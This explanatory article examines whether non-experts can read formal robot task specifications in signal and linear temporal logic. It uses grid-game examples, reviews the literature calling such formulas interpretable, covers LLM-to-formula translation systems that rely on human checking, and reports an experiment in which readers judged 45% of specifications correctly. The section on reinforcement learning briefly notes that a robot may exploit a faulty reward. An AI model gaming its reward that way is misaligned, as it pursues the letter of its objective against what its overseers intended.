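# Can non-experts read formal robot task specifications?

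## Robot task specifications and what reading one involves

A robot task specification states what a robot must achieve and what it must avoid, in a form precise enough for a computer to check. A planner, the software that works out where the robot goes and when, chooses among the behaviors that meet these conditions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot that has to visit the kitchen periodically, recharge periodically, stay within range of the wifi router and keep off an epoxy floor. Engineers often write requirements like these in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.

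Someone who supervises a delivery robot, or lives with a household one, may need to read its specification to decide whether its rules are right before it starts work. Researchers often call formal specifications interpretable, which suggests that such a person could do this. Whether they could depends a good deal on what "reading" means, because a person can know every symbol in a formula and still have little idea what the robot is free to do.

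### A small robot on a grid

Experimenters have tested readers with simple grid games, and one small game is enough to show all the parts. Under the rules in *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), the robot wins if it reaches a goal square within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent, which never moves.

In this example, the board is seven columns wide and five rows high, and each square is written as (column, row), counting from the bottom left. The robot starts at (1,1), the goal is at (7,1), and the opponent is between them at (4,1). At each step the robot moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Distance is the larger of the column gap and the row gap, so a diagonal neighbor is one space away. The danger zone is therefore columns 3 to 5 of the bottom two rows, and the robot has to go around it through row 3 or higher.

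A specification for this robot looks like this, with T standing for step 30:

`F_[0,T] (dist_goal < 1)  ∧  G_[0,T] (dist_opp > 1)`

The letter F means "eventually", G means "always", and the symbol ∧ means "and". The subscript gives the time interval over which the operator applies, here from step 0 to step 30 inclusive. So the left half requires the robot to stand on the goal square at some step in that interval, and the right half requires it to be more than one space from the opponent at every step in it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, use the standard terms, calling reaching the goal a liveness requirement (something good eventually happens) and avoiding the opponent a safety requirement (something bad never happens).

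The language is signal temporal logic (STL), which extends the older linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL works with true-or-false facts such as "the robot is in the lab". An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is one particular sequence of states. For a moving robot, a trace is also called a trajectory. STL replaces LTL's true-or-false facts with comparisons between measured quantities, such as a distance and a threshold, and adds time limits to the operators.

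| Operator | Meaning in LTL | Meaning in STL, with an interval from a to b |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` (next) | p holds in the next state | not among the basic STL operators |
| `F p` (eventually) | p holds at least once, now or later | p holds at some time from a to b |
| `G p` (always) | p holds now and in every later state | p holds at every time from a to b |
| `p U q` (until) | q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that | q holds at some time from a to b, and p holds from now up to that time |

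Of the four operators, U needs the most careful reading. Tumova and colleagues define a trace as satisfying `p U q` at position i if q holds at some position j no earlier than i, and p holds at every position from i up to but not including j. F and G are defined from U, with `F p` short for `true U p` and `G p` short for "not eventually not p". Intervals are measured from the moment of evaluation, so the interval on an F inside a G is measured afresh from every step.

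U also gives another way to write the grid task:

`(dist_opp > 1) U_[0,T] (dist_goal < 1)`

This version requires the robot to stay clear only until it arrives, whereas the version with G requires it to stay clear through step 30. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) writes the general pattern as `(¬b) U (g ∧ ¬b)`, where ¬ means "not", b is the thing to avoid and g is the goal. The second `¬b` covers the moment of arrival, which U alone does not. On this board the goal is three spaces from the opponent, so the second `¬b` would make no difference.

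### One trace that satisfies the formula and one that does not

The table follows two robots for their first ten steps. Both then wait on the goal square until step 30.

| Step | Trace A | Distance to opponent | Trace B | Distance to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1) | 3 | (1,1) | 3 |
| 1 | (1,2) | 3 | (1,2) | 3 |
| 2 | (1,3) | 3 | (2,2) | 2 |
| 3 | (2,3) | 2 | (3,2) | **1** |
| 4 | (3,3) | 2 | (4,2) | **1** |
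| 5 | (4,3) | 2 | (5,2) | **1** |
| 6 | (5,3) | 2 | (6,2) | 2 |
| 7 | (6,3) | 2 | (7,2) | 3 |
| 8 | (7,3) | 3 | (7,1), goal | 3 |
| 9 | (7,2) | 3 | (7,1) | 3 |
| 10 | (7,1), goal | 3 | (7,1) | 3 |

Trace A satisfies the specification because it reaches the goal at step 10 and its distance from the opponent never falls below 2. Trace B reaches the goal two steps sooner but passes right beside the opponent at steps 3, 4 and 5, so the G half is false, which makes the whole formula false. A robot that stayed on its starting square for all 30 steps would be safe but would still fail, because it would never reach the goal.

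Even here, a reader must know conventions that the symbols do not show. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Baharisangari, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) defines intervals that exclude the final step, which would shift every deadline above by one step. It also distinguishes a strong from a weak sense of "satisfies" for traces that stop early. If Trace A had ended on arrival at step 10, the requirement to stay clear through step 30 would fail in the strong sense and hold in the weak one.

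### Formula, tree and English

Nobody has to show a specification in logical symbols. Siu and colleagues used three forms of presentation, and the grid task fits each of them. The raw formula is the line of symbols above. A decision tree is a branching diagram of yes-or-no tests:

```
On the goal at some step from 0 to 30?
├── no:  violates the specification
└── yes: more than one space from the opponent
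         at every step from 0 to 30?
         ├── no:  violates the specification
         └── yes: satisfies the specification
```

An English rendering puts the symbols into words. The experimenters gave each proposition its own line and indented the nested parts, roughly like this:

```
Both of the following hold:
    At some time from step 0 to step 30:
        the distance to the goal is less than 1
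    At every time from step 0 to step 30:
        the distance to the opponent is greater than 1
```

A more fluent rendering would be "Reach the goal within 30 steps and never come within one space of the opponent."

The tree and the formula have the same content, and one can be converted mechanically into the other. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) explains that the tests along each path from the top of the tree to an outcome are joined by "and", and paths that end in the same outcome are joined by "or". The tree above has one path to "satisfies", and joining its two tests with "and" gives the original formula.

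This tree classifies whole traces as acceptable or unacceptable. Other decision trees test the robot's current situation and end in an action, such as "move up". Such a tree is a policy, a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, and reading it is a different task from reading a tree that classifies traces.

Decision diagrams are similar to trees, but their branches can rejoin after splitting. Branches in a tree cannot, because at most one path connects any two nodes, as *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) notes. Suppose the robot could win at either of two goals, and the tests run in the order "reached goal A?", "reached goal B?", "stayed clear?". A tree needs two copies of the stay-clear test, one below each successful branch, while a diagram can route both branches into a single copy. Putting the stay-clear test first would avoid this repetition,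 but some conditions require repetition in any order. To test whether a robot visited an odd number of ten rooms, a tree needs 1,023 tests and a diagram needs 19. In comparing the two, *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* (Florio, Martins and colleagues, 2022) points out that the width of a diagram does not have to grow exponentially with its depth.

### Four things "reading" can mean

The easiest task is recognizing symbols. A reader who knows that G with a subscript means "at every step in this interval" can do it, and a reader who doesn't could mostly rely on a printed key.

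Judging whether a trace satisfies a formula takes more work, because the reader has to apply the operators to a particular sequence of states, as in the table above. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, call this trace satisfaction and treat it as a direct test of whether someone knows what the operators mean. For the grid formula, the reader only has to check two columns. Nested operators make the task slower. For "Whenever the battery is low, the robot reaches the charger within five steps", the reader has to look ahead from every step where the battery is low.

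Predicting the robot's next move is harder still, partly because a specification may allow more than one. Suppose the robot moves to (2,1) on its first step. The formula then rules out a move to the right, which would bring the robot next to the opponent, but it allows moving up, moving left or staying put, and doesn't rank them. To predict which the robot will do, a reader needs other information, such as whether the planner prefers short routes. The reader also has to consider time. A robot still on its starting square at step 20 has to leave at once, either up or to the right, because the shortest safe route takes ten steps. The specification doesn't give that route, so the reader has to work it out.

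The most demanding task is judging whether every behavior that the specification permits is acceptable. Anyone who approves a robot's rules makes this judgment, knowingly or not, because the planner may return any plan that satisfies them. Siu and colleagues distinguish this task from trace satisfaction, noting that their question concerned all possible traces, while the earlier LTL work concerned specific ones. They also think their question is closer to practice, because an operator would more likely check a set of rules than go through traces one at a time.

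### When a specification is valid

A little set notation makes this exact. Let S be the set of feasible plans that satisfy the formula, where "feasible" means that the robot could carry them out on this board. Let W be the set of plans that win. The specification is valid if S contains at least one plan and every plan in S is also in W:

`S ≠ ∅  and  S ⊆ W`

A specification can fail in two ways. Either S is empty because no plan satisfies the formula, or some plan in S lies outside W, so the robot can follow its rules exactly and still lose. The condition that S is not empty has to be stated separately, because "every plan in S wins" is trivially true when S contains no plans.

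The original grid specification is valid. A robot can lose only by coming too close to the opponent or by running out of time, and each half of the formula rules out one of these. There is also a plan that satisfies the formula, Trace A. S is somewhat smaller than W, because a robot that reached the goal at step 10 and then drifted back toward the opponent would already have won but would still violate the G half. This doesn't affect validity, since a specification may forbid some winning plans as long as it permits no losing ones. With the U version, S and W are the same.

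Now delete the G half, leaving only this:

`F_[0,T] (dist_goal < 1)`

Trace B satisfies the specification because the robot is on the goal at step 8, but the robot loses because it came within one space of the opponent at step 3. Trace B is therefore in S but not in W, and this one example is enough to show that the specification is invalid. Hurley and colleagues describe this kind of demonstration as effectively a proof by contradiction.

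Smaller edits cause the same problems and are easier to miss. If both halves stay but the deadline in the F half moves from step 30 to step 40, a robot can satisfy the formula by waiting on its starting square for 25 steps, then taking the safe route and arriving at step 35, five steps too late to win. If the deadline moves to step 9, S becomes empty because no safe route is that short. All of these formulas look similar.

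Showing that a specification is valid also takes more work than showing that it is invalid. One losing plan is enough to show that it is invalid, but to show that it is valid, the reader has to rule out every possible losing plan. With five choices at each of 30 steps, there are 5³⁰ sequences of moves, about 9 × 10²⁰, including those that run off the board. That is too many to check one by one, so the reader needs an argument that covers all of them, like the one above about the two ways to lose. To build that argument, the reader first has to think of the ways to lose.

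### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification captures what people want from the system. Hurley and colleagues take this distinction from the IEEE standard for software, and note that other fields define validation differently and that some people doubt the two activities are separate.

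The grid game shows why the separation is useful. Suppose a planner receives the specification without its G half and returns Trace B. A program that checks the trace finds the robot on the goal at step 8 and correctly reports that the plan satisfies the shortened specification, even though the robot loses. More generally, Quartey explains that a plan that is correct by construction is correct given its specification, the link between the symbols and real objects, and the model of what the robot's actions do. Whether the specification expresses the user's intent is an additional question, and it may matter more. Hurley and colleagues quote the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them.

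Because the game's winning conditions are explicit, a program could do the validation by searching for a plan that satisfies the formula but loses. The experimenters made the conditions explicit so that each question would have a right answer, and they used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are much harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". If somebody could state W completely, an engineer could put it into the specification and leave the rest to software. Human validation is worthwhile when part of W exists only in people's heads.

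The same difficulty comes up when a language model translates an English request into a formula. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), a central challenge is that people without training in formal methods struggle to tell whether the formula matches what the request meant, even when the model produces syntactically correct LTL.

### Why exact meaning does not make for easy reading

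Once the conventions are fixed, every LTL or STL formula is either true or false of any given trace, and two people who disagree can settle the matter by calculation. This makes formulas less ambiguous than ordinary language, but not necessarily clearer, because the definitions fix the answer for each trace separately, while a person validating a robot's rules needs to know something about all the traces together.

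One source of difficulty is that a formula allows whatever it does not exclude, while human listeners are used to filling in what is left unsaid. Quartey gives the example `F(k ∧ F f)`, where k stands for being in the kitchen and f for being at the fridge. A robot that visits the fridge, then the kitchen, then the fridge again satisfies this formula, even though it looks like "go to the kitchen, then to the fridge". Replacing the inner `F f` with `X F f` requires a fridge visit strictly after the kitchen but still does not forbid an earlier one.

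Familiar words also cause trouble. Greenman and colleagues found that even people with training in LTL misread "until" in more than one way. Some think `x U y` is satisfied if x goes on forever, although the definition requires y to happen at some point. Others assume that x has to stop when y begins, which the definition does not require. An English translation that uses the word "until" is open to both misreadings and can hide them. Someone who translates `Red U Green` as "Red is on until Green is on" has produced an acceptable translation without showing that they know which traces it covers. The software won't catch the mistake either, because a tool applies the property as written, whatever its author thought it meant.

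### Feeling that one understands, and being right

One common way to find out whether people understand a specification is to ask them how clear they find it. Another is to give them a problem with a known answer and count how often they get it right. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a good result on one cannot substitute for a good result on the other.

A survey of people who work with behavior trees, diagrams that organize a robot's checks and actions into a hierarchy, is an example of the first kind. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that 72% of answers described the robot's decision-making logic and missions as easier to understand with behavior trees, while 17% described no significant effect and 10% a negative one. This is useful evidence about what practitioners like to work with, but it doesn't measure how often they would be right about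 what a given tree makes the robot do.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured both how well people predicted an AI's decisions and whether they felt they understood it. Their 200 participants looked at line charts and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. Highlighted regions explained the AI's decision, and the experimenters varied how accurately these marked the part of the chart that mattered. With fully correct explanations, participants predicted 69% of decisions correctly on average, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the least correct explanations, accuracy fell to 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but 37% still agreed that they understood. Across the whole study, self-ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy, at 0.24 or below, though the correlation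 was somewhat stronger, between 0.28 and 0.43, among people whose explanations were fully correct.

Highlighted charts are very different from temporal logic, so these numbers do not carry over to robot specifications. Still, the gap between confidence and competence is reason enough to want a test with right answers before accepting that a specification is readable. The choice of test also matters. Of the 23 people with fully correct explanations who predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, only 12 could name the pattern it used. Nine named a wrong pattern and two reported none.

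## The claim that formal specifications are transparent, and its evidence

Researchers who call temporal logic interpretable usually base the claim on properties of its formulas, and have rarely tested whether people can read the formulas. The properties are real, and engineers have good reasons to value them.

### The case for calling formulas transparent

Formal specifications are usually compared with neural networks. A network that controls a robot has many parameters, most of which have no meaning anyone could state, whereas every number in an STL formula is a threshold or a time limit attached to a named quantity. Siu and colleagues infer that the field mostly uses "interpretable" to mean that the numbers have meanings, and sometimes also that the specification is not too large or complex, by a standard nobody states.

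Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) make one of the strongest claims that formal specifications are transparent, in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Rewards for complex tasks are hard to write, and a robot may exploit a faulty one, so Li and colleagues generate the reward from a temporal-logic specification. They call their language easily interpretable because it is "very similar to plain English", and they expect that a reward people can understand will bring the robot's objectives closer to human intent.

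The logic was useful in the article's experiment, in which two robots cooked and served hot dogs. Adding the fact that a gripper cannot be open and closed at once led the software to drop a transition from its task diagram that would have required both. Software can combine formulas in this way because their meaning is exact. The comparison with English is less convincing, because the article's main text describes the tasks in English, with phrases such as "do not serve until a hot dog and a customer are detected", and leaves the full task formulas to a supplement.

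The case for transparency also draws on machine checking. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a model checker explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them satisfy the specification or returns a trace that violates it. They add that specifications are more concise and more expressive than rewards or demonstrations, and they see formal methods as a promising way to turn opaque learned policies into "transparent, reliable, and trustworthy solutions". Model checking is a strong argument for reliability but provides little evidence of transparency, because the checker gives the same answer whether or not anyone understands the formula.

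Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start with an existing policy and search for a formula that explains it. Each candidate formula combines an F part, for what the robot is trying to achieve, with a G part, for the conditions it maintains throughout. Their program trains a new policy to satisfy each candidate and compares the new policy's choices of action with the original's. If a similar formula gives a closer match, the search moves to that one. The "best" explanation is the formula whose policy matches the original most closely. They hope to help people such as a passenger who wants to know why a self-driving car suddenly stopped, but a close match between two policies doesn't show that the passenger would understand the formula.

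The word "interpretable" also appears in paper titles. Siu and colleagues cite examples including *Interpretable apprenticeship learning with temporal logic specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) and *Learning interpretable models expressed in linear temporal logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019). A recent example is *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025).

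### What a published formula looks like

Siu and colleagues quote the following formula as a simple case. It comes from a 2021 paper by Aasi and colleagues, whose program learns STL formulas from data. The symbol ∨ means "or".

```
φ  = (φ1 ∧ φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ3)

φ1 = G_[470,491] (z < 1.69)
φ2 = G_[473,490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
φ3 = F_[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

In English, the formula means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y is at least 3.31 throughout times 473 to 490; otherwise, y is below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Anyone who knows the operators can translate it this way. To picture the behavior, the reader also has to know what z and y measure, in what units, and whether the formula describes desired behavior or behavior to be detected.

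The English version also hides a timing difficulty. "If" and "then" suggest that the condition is settled first. Here, z could stay below 1.69 until the last moment, time 491, and break the limit then, after the interval for v_y has ended. Someone watching the system at time 480 might not be able to tell which of the two requirements applies.

Experts can trip over much shorter formulas. Manganaris and colleagues illustrate LTL with an office robot, and the safety part of their formula, as printed, is this:

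`G C_busy ⇒ ¬C`

Here `C_busy` means that the conference room is occupied, `C` means that the robot is in it, and ⇒ means "implies". According to the caption, the robot never visits the room when it is occupied. By the usual convention, however, G applies only to what directly follows it. The printed formula therefore means that if the room is occupied forever, the robot is not in it at the first step, though it could enter at the second. The intended formula is `G (C_busy ⇒ ¬C)`. A knowledgeable reader will probably supply the parentheses without noticing, which does no harm in a survey but would be a problem when checking a formula before it goes to a planner.

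### A word that few people define

Siu and colleagues build on two earlier complaints about artificial intelligence research in general. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton objected that people claim interpretability without saying what they mean by it. He distinguished several meanings, including that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation, and that a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. Aasi's formula comes fairly close to meeting the first standard once someone has explained the variables, but a person approving a robot's rules needs something closer to the second.

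Some definitions of interpretability center on the human reader. Siu and colleagues adopt one from Kulkarni and colleagues, who define it as the extent to which an agent's behavior is consistent with a person's expectations. Examining the formula alone cannot establish this, because it depends on what people expect after reading the formula.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg made the other complaint in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), which looked at 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. Four of the papers cited relevant social science, one built a model on it, and none included any empirical testing, according to the summary by Suh, Hurley and colleagues in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

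### The audit of 25 papers

Siu and colleagues applied Miller's scoring to temporal logic. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2012 to 2022 with this query:

`(interpretable OR explainable OR transparency) "temporal logic"`

The search returned 38 papers. A paper counted as on topic if it claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. This included papers that used a specification as an intermediate step in the hope of making an automated process more interpretable. The one review article automatically counted as off topic. The 25 on-topic papers were scored on two criteria.

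| Criterion | Score | What the score means | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | 0 | Cites no social science in support of its approach | 22 |
| Data-driven | 1 | Cites social science showing that its way of improving interpretability suits people | 3 |
| Data-driven | 2 | Also builds the cited method into its algorithm | 0 |
| Validation | 0 | Reports no test with human readers | 25 |
| Validation | 1 | Had people other than the authors interpret the specifications that its method produced | 0 |

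Siu and colleagues found only one explicit attempt to make learned specifications more interpretable, by Aasi and colleagues, who aimed for concise decision trees. Siu and colleagues consider this a reasonable heuristic but note that it comes with no supporting literature or evidence that it works.

The audit is small, and another search might have found other papers. Siu and colleagues searched one database with one query, which had no term for "readable", "understandable" or "comprehension", words that researchers interested in human readers might well use. They do not list the 25 papers or report how often the scorers agreed, so checking the scores would mean repeating the work. Even if the 25 were a random sample of all such papers, finding none that tested readers would be compatible with up to about 11% of the literature having done so.

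The count of zero also covers only papers that claimed their own method was interpretable. Other researchers had tested people reading formal notation, though all the participants in the studies Siu and colleagues found had some formal training. Researchers have also run at least one small test in which people predicted a robot's actions.

The scorers also had a thesis. In the same paper, they report an experiment in which people judged only 45% of specifications correctly, and they urge the field to stop describing formal semantics as inherently interpretable. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse precise semantics with interpretability. People with this view might score a borderline citation harshly, but they would have less room to do so when scoring validation, since a paper normally either reports participants or doesn't. The scorers are also not hostile outsiders, because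 Leahy and Mann develop methods for working with STL.

Suh and colleagues, again including Siu, later did a much larger count covering explainable AI as a whole. They identified 18,254 papers, of which 253 contained terms suggesting that people took part in an evaluation. They read those 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found 128 that included some form of human study, or 0.7% of the total.

That percentage is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their list did not include "user study". Smaller reviews that they cite found much more testing. Wells and Bednarz found user tests in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and Nauta and colleagues found them in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. If one in five temporal-logic papers had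 tested readers, a random 25 would contain no tests only about 0.4% of the time, so zero out of 25 looks low even for a small sample.

The number of studies also doesn't indicate their quality. Suh and colleagues complain that many evaluations simply asked people whether they found something explainable, or which of two explanations they found more explainable. *RESTL* (2025), which presents a method for translating English into STL, includes a human evaluation of this general kind. Annotators consistently preferred its formulas as more concise and readable, but the evaluation didn't measure how well they understood the formulas.

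### Robots that leave the check to a person

The question has become more practical now that language models translate ordinary instructions into temporal logic, because somebody has to notice when the translation is wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes three safeguards: ensuring that the formula is syntactically valid, estimating how reliable the translation is, and representing the scene's geometry explicitly. It also reports that several failure modes remain. Many designers also rely on a person to catch errors. The systems below are examples, not a survey of the field.

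Some papers rely on specialists to check the specifications. In *T3 Planner* (2025), a language model writes the STL, and annotators familiar with formal methods check its syntax and meaning. This is a sensible precaution in a research project, but it doesn't show that the robot's users could do the same.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the user a narrower job. The system builds an LTL formula one piece at a time. At each step, a language model answers the same question several times, and conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns the answers into a set that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one answer, a second model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the answers in both. If several remain, the user chooses among them. If the right answer is missing, the user is supposed to notice and stop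 the translation.

The system rarely needs the user's help. Sundarsingh and colleagues report a translation success rate of 99% with user intervention as low as 0.378%, and the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user at least once from 36.5% to 4%. These figures don't measure how often a non-expert would answer correctly. The user sees only the hard cases, and may have to choose between temporal operators that even trained people confuse. A wrong choice produces a wrong formula, however well calibrated the models are.

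LIMP, a system that Quartey describes, uses fixed rules to turn the logical formula into a list of subgoals in English, so the user doesn't have to read the formula. For "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it", the first subgoal is to be near the toy without having picked it up. The user confirms the list or types a correction, and the language model tries again. A list like this is closer to a plan than to a full specification, which probably makes it easier to judge.

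LIMP makes errors that a user would need to catch. On 37 instructions with complicated ordering, its sequence of subgoals matched the instructor's intention 76% of the time without correction. Quartey's main evaluation, on 150 instructions, did not involve users. He also reports that success rates improve within a few rounds of correction, but not how often a user would approve an incorrect list, so this does not test whether users can read the list either.

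*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does include a study with people. Its system uses LTL to decide the order in which a team of robots should deal with fires, leaks and injuries. Eighteen volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, supervised the robots in simulation. With the system's help, the non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds, and the volunteers' workload and heart rate fell too. Human checking also seemed to matter a good deal. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered the plan quality score from 9.8 to 5.9.

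None of these measurements shows whether the volunteers understood the rules. The non-specialists also intervened less, averaging 0.3 interactions compared with 1.1 for the experts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity with the domain. The non-specialists may have had less to correct, or they may have missed problems that the experts saw.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the operator an explanation only when something is wrong. A language model turns the command into STL, and a program checks whether the robot could physically carry out each part. If the program finds an impossible part, the language model explains the problem in English and suggests a change. The check can catch errors that language models miss. In one test, a school bus had to make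 a stop it could not reach because a school zone was closed. Three language models judged the mission feasible or possibly feasible, but the program correctly rejected it. Choi and colleagues report no human participants, so they did not test whether operators understand the explanations.

The program also has no way to tell whether a feasible formula is the one the operator wanted. In another of their examples, the command includes "Do not enter t1 before you reach g1", where t1 is a restricted area and g1 a goal. ChatGPT-4o translated this as:

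`G_[0,T] (¬t1 U_[0,T] g1)`

The formula would be correct without the G, which requires "stay out of t1 until you reach g1" to hold starting from every moment of the mission. A robot standing in t1 violates that requirement even if it has already been to g1, so the formula bans t1 for the whole mission, while the command allowed the robot to enter after reaching g1. The program's simplification step would have imposed the same ban to make the check easier, but the original formula was supposed to express the command. The mistake only made the robot more cautious, and a small drone completed the mission. However, the program had accepted the formula as feasible, and the system explains only what it rejects, so it would not have alerted an operator to the error.

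## The 2023 capture-the-flag experiment: formula, decision tree or English

Siu and colleagues audited the literature and also tested whether people could tell a valid specification from an invalid one. They believe theirs was the first such experiment to include people with no training in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specification languages come from. On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, and they did not do significantly better with English or a decision tree than with a formula.

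### Participants, training and task

Sixty-two adults completed the experiment. Siu and colleagues recruited them from a volunteer pool at MIT's Behavioral Research Lab, which includes members of the general public, and by emailing formal methods research groups other than their own. Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5. Some misunderstood the topics, for example by mistaking everyday arithmetic for formal logic, so the experimenters read participants' written explanations and lowered ratings that looked too high, but never raised any. After these corrections, the experimenters counted the 13 people with a rating of 4 or 5 as familiar with formal methods.

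Everyone received $5 for finishing and 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best scorer won an extra $25. Someone with an average score would have earned about $14.

Before the test, participants learned the game's rules, the STL notation and how to read a decision tree. They then answered practice questions about the game and each specification format, with feedback after every question.

The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and returning it to its home region while avoiding the red team. Only some boards had red players, and these never moved. Each participant worked through 30 cases, picked at random from a pool of 60. A case showed a starting board and a specification for the blue team, and the participant chose one of three answers:

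- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

Participants then rated their confidence in the answer on a five-point scale.

Each case showed either the raw formula, the indented English version or a decision tree. The tree was a natural choice because existing programs that learn STL from data produce such trees, and machine-learning researchers often describe decision trees as intrinsically interpretable.

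The experimenters measured a specification's complexity by its number of symbols, counting repeats, and by the depth of its syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a formula nest inside each other. In the formula for "eventually reach the goal and always stay clear", the "and" is at the top of the tree, "eventually" and "always" are one level down, and the comparisons they apply to are below that. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and depths of 2 to 4. Siu told MIT News that each was equivalent to a paragraph of text at most, and much shorter than the rules of any real system.

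Siu and colleagues expected people to be more accurate and more confident if they knew more about formal methods, had more education, saw something other than a raw formula, or read a simpler specification.

### How bad is 45%?

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, with a standard deviation of 6.1. In percentages, that is 45% ± 20%, where the 20 is the variation among individual scores, not the uncertainty in the average. A rough calculation from these figures puts the average for similar people between 40% and 50%.

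Whether 45% is bad depends on what someone could score without reading the specifications. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so we can calculate a few benchmarks. The figures in this table are calculated from the reported design, not results from the experiment.

| Way of answering without reading | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the three answers at random | about 33% |
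| Flip a coin for valid or invalid, then guess the reason if invalid | about 38% |
| Always answer "valid" | about 50% |

Participants clearly did better than random guessing, so they got some information from the specifications. They did no better than a person who approved everything, and possibly a little worse, though the five-point gap could be chance. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody had told participants that half of the cases were valid. More importantly, it is unfair because they caught some faulty specifications, which a person who approves everything never does.

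The scoring was also strict. A participant who rejected a specification because "no plan can satisfy it", when blue could satisfy it and still lose, got no credit. That answer would have been good enough for someone deciding whether to let a robot start work, because it would have kept the faulty rules out of use. The share of correct accept-or-reject decisions was therefore at least 45% and probably higher, but a coin flip would score 50% on that easier question.

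Some people were much better at this than others. If everyone had the same 45% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.7 questions, but the actual standard deviation was more than twice that.

### Who did better

The main analysis was a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the chance of a correct answer. A p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold, means a result this strong would be unlikely if the factor made no difference.

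| Factor | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|
| Whether the specification was really valid | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Familiarity with formal methods | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Level of education | Significant (p = 0.014) |
| Format: formula, English or tree | Not significant |
| Syntax-tree depth and number of symbols | Not significant |
| Age | Not significant |

Familiarity with formal methods helped, but not much. Its correlation with score was 0.279, so differences in familiarity account for about 8% of the differences in score when both are ranked. Scores varied considerably even among the 13 people who knew formal methods. The effect of education is less certain. It was significant in the regression but not in a simpler follow-up correlation (p = 0.079), and Siu and colleagues did not examine it further because a category such as "master's degree" covers people with very different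 training.

### The tendency to approve

The most worrying result for anyone who relies on human checking is that participants were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose. For each type of case, Siu and colleagues compared how many right and wrong answers each participant gave. They expressed the difference as Cohen's d, which measures it in standard deviations; by convention, 0.8 counts as large. For specifications that allowed blue to lose, d was -1.12. For valid specifications, which people more often judged correctly, it was 0.82.

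The evidence of bias is the contrast between the valid and invalid cases, not the negative figure alone. Someone who guessed evenly among the three answers would be wrong twice as often as right on every type of case. The contrast is fairly large, because if people got more than half of the valid cases right and 45% overall, they must have got only about 40% or less of the invalid ones right.

Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. They connect it with older findings in psychology that people take longer to process negative information than positive, tend to avoid mental effort, and prefer to leave things as they are. They also report signs of the same bias in earlier experiments with trained readers.

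They suggest more specifically that people stop too early. A participant may look for one winning plan that satisfies the specification, find it, and answer "valid" without considering what else the specification allows. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, or settling for the first option that seems good enough.

It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose that blue starts in its home region and has this specification (an illustration, not one of the experiment's 60 cases):

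`F_[0,T] (at_flag)  ∧  F_[0,T] (at_home)`

The formula requires blue to be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. Most readers will picture a robot that fetches the flag and brings it back, which satisfies the formula and wins. But a robot that walks to the flag and stays there also satisfies the formula without winning, because it was at home at step 0. The specification is therefore invalid, but a reader who considers only the first plan will approve it.

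The pattern of errors fits this explanation reasonably well. People who search for a single winning plan should notice when no plan exists and go wrong mainly when both winning and losing plans exist, whereas people who just tend to say yes should do badly on both kinds of invalid specification. The large deficit that Siu and colleagues report was on the specifications that allowed a loss. However, they did not record which plans people considered, and they offer the explanation only as a possibility.

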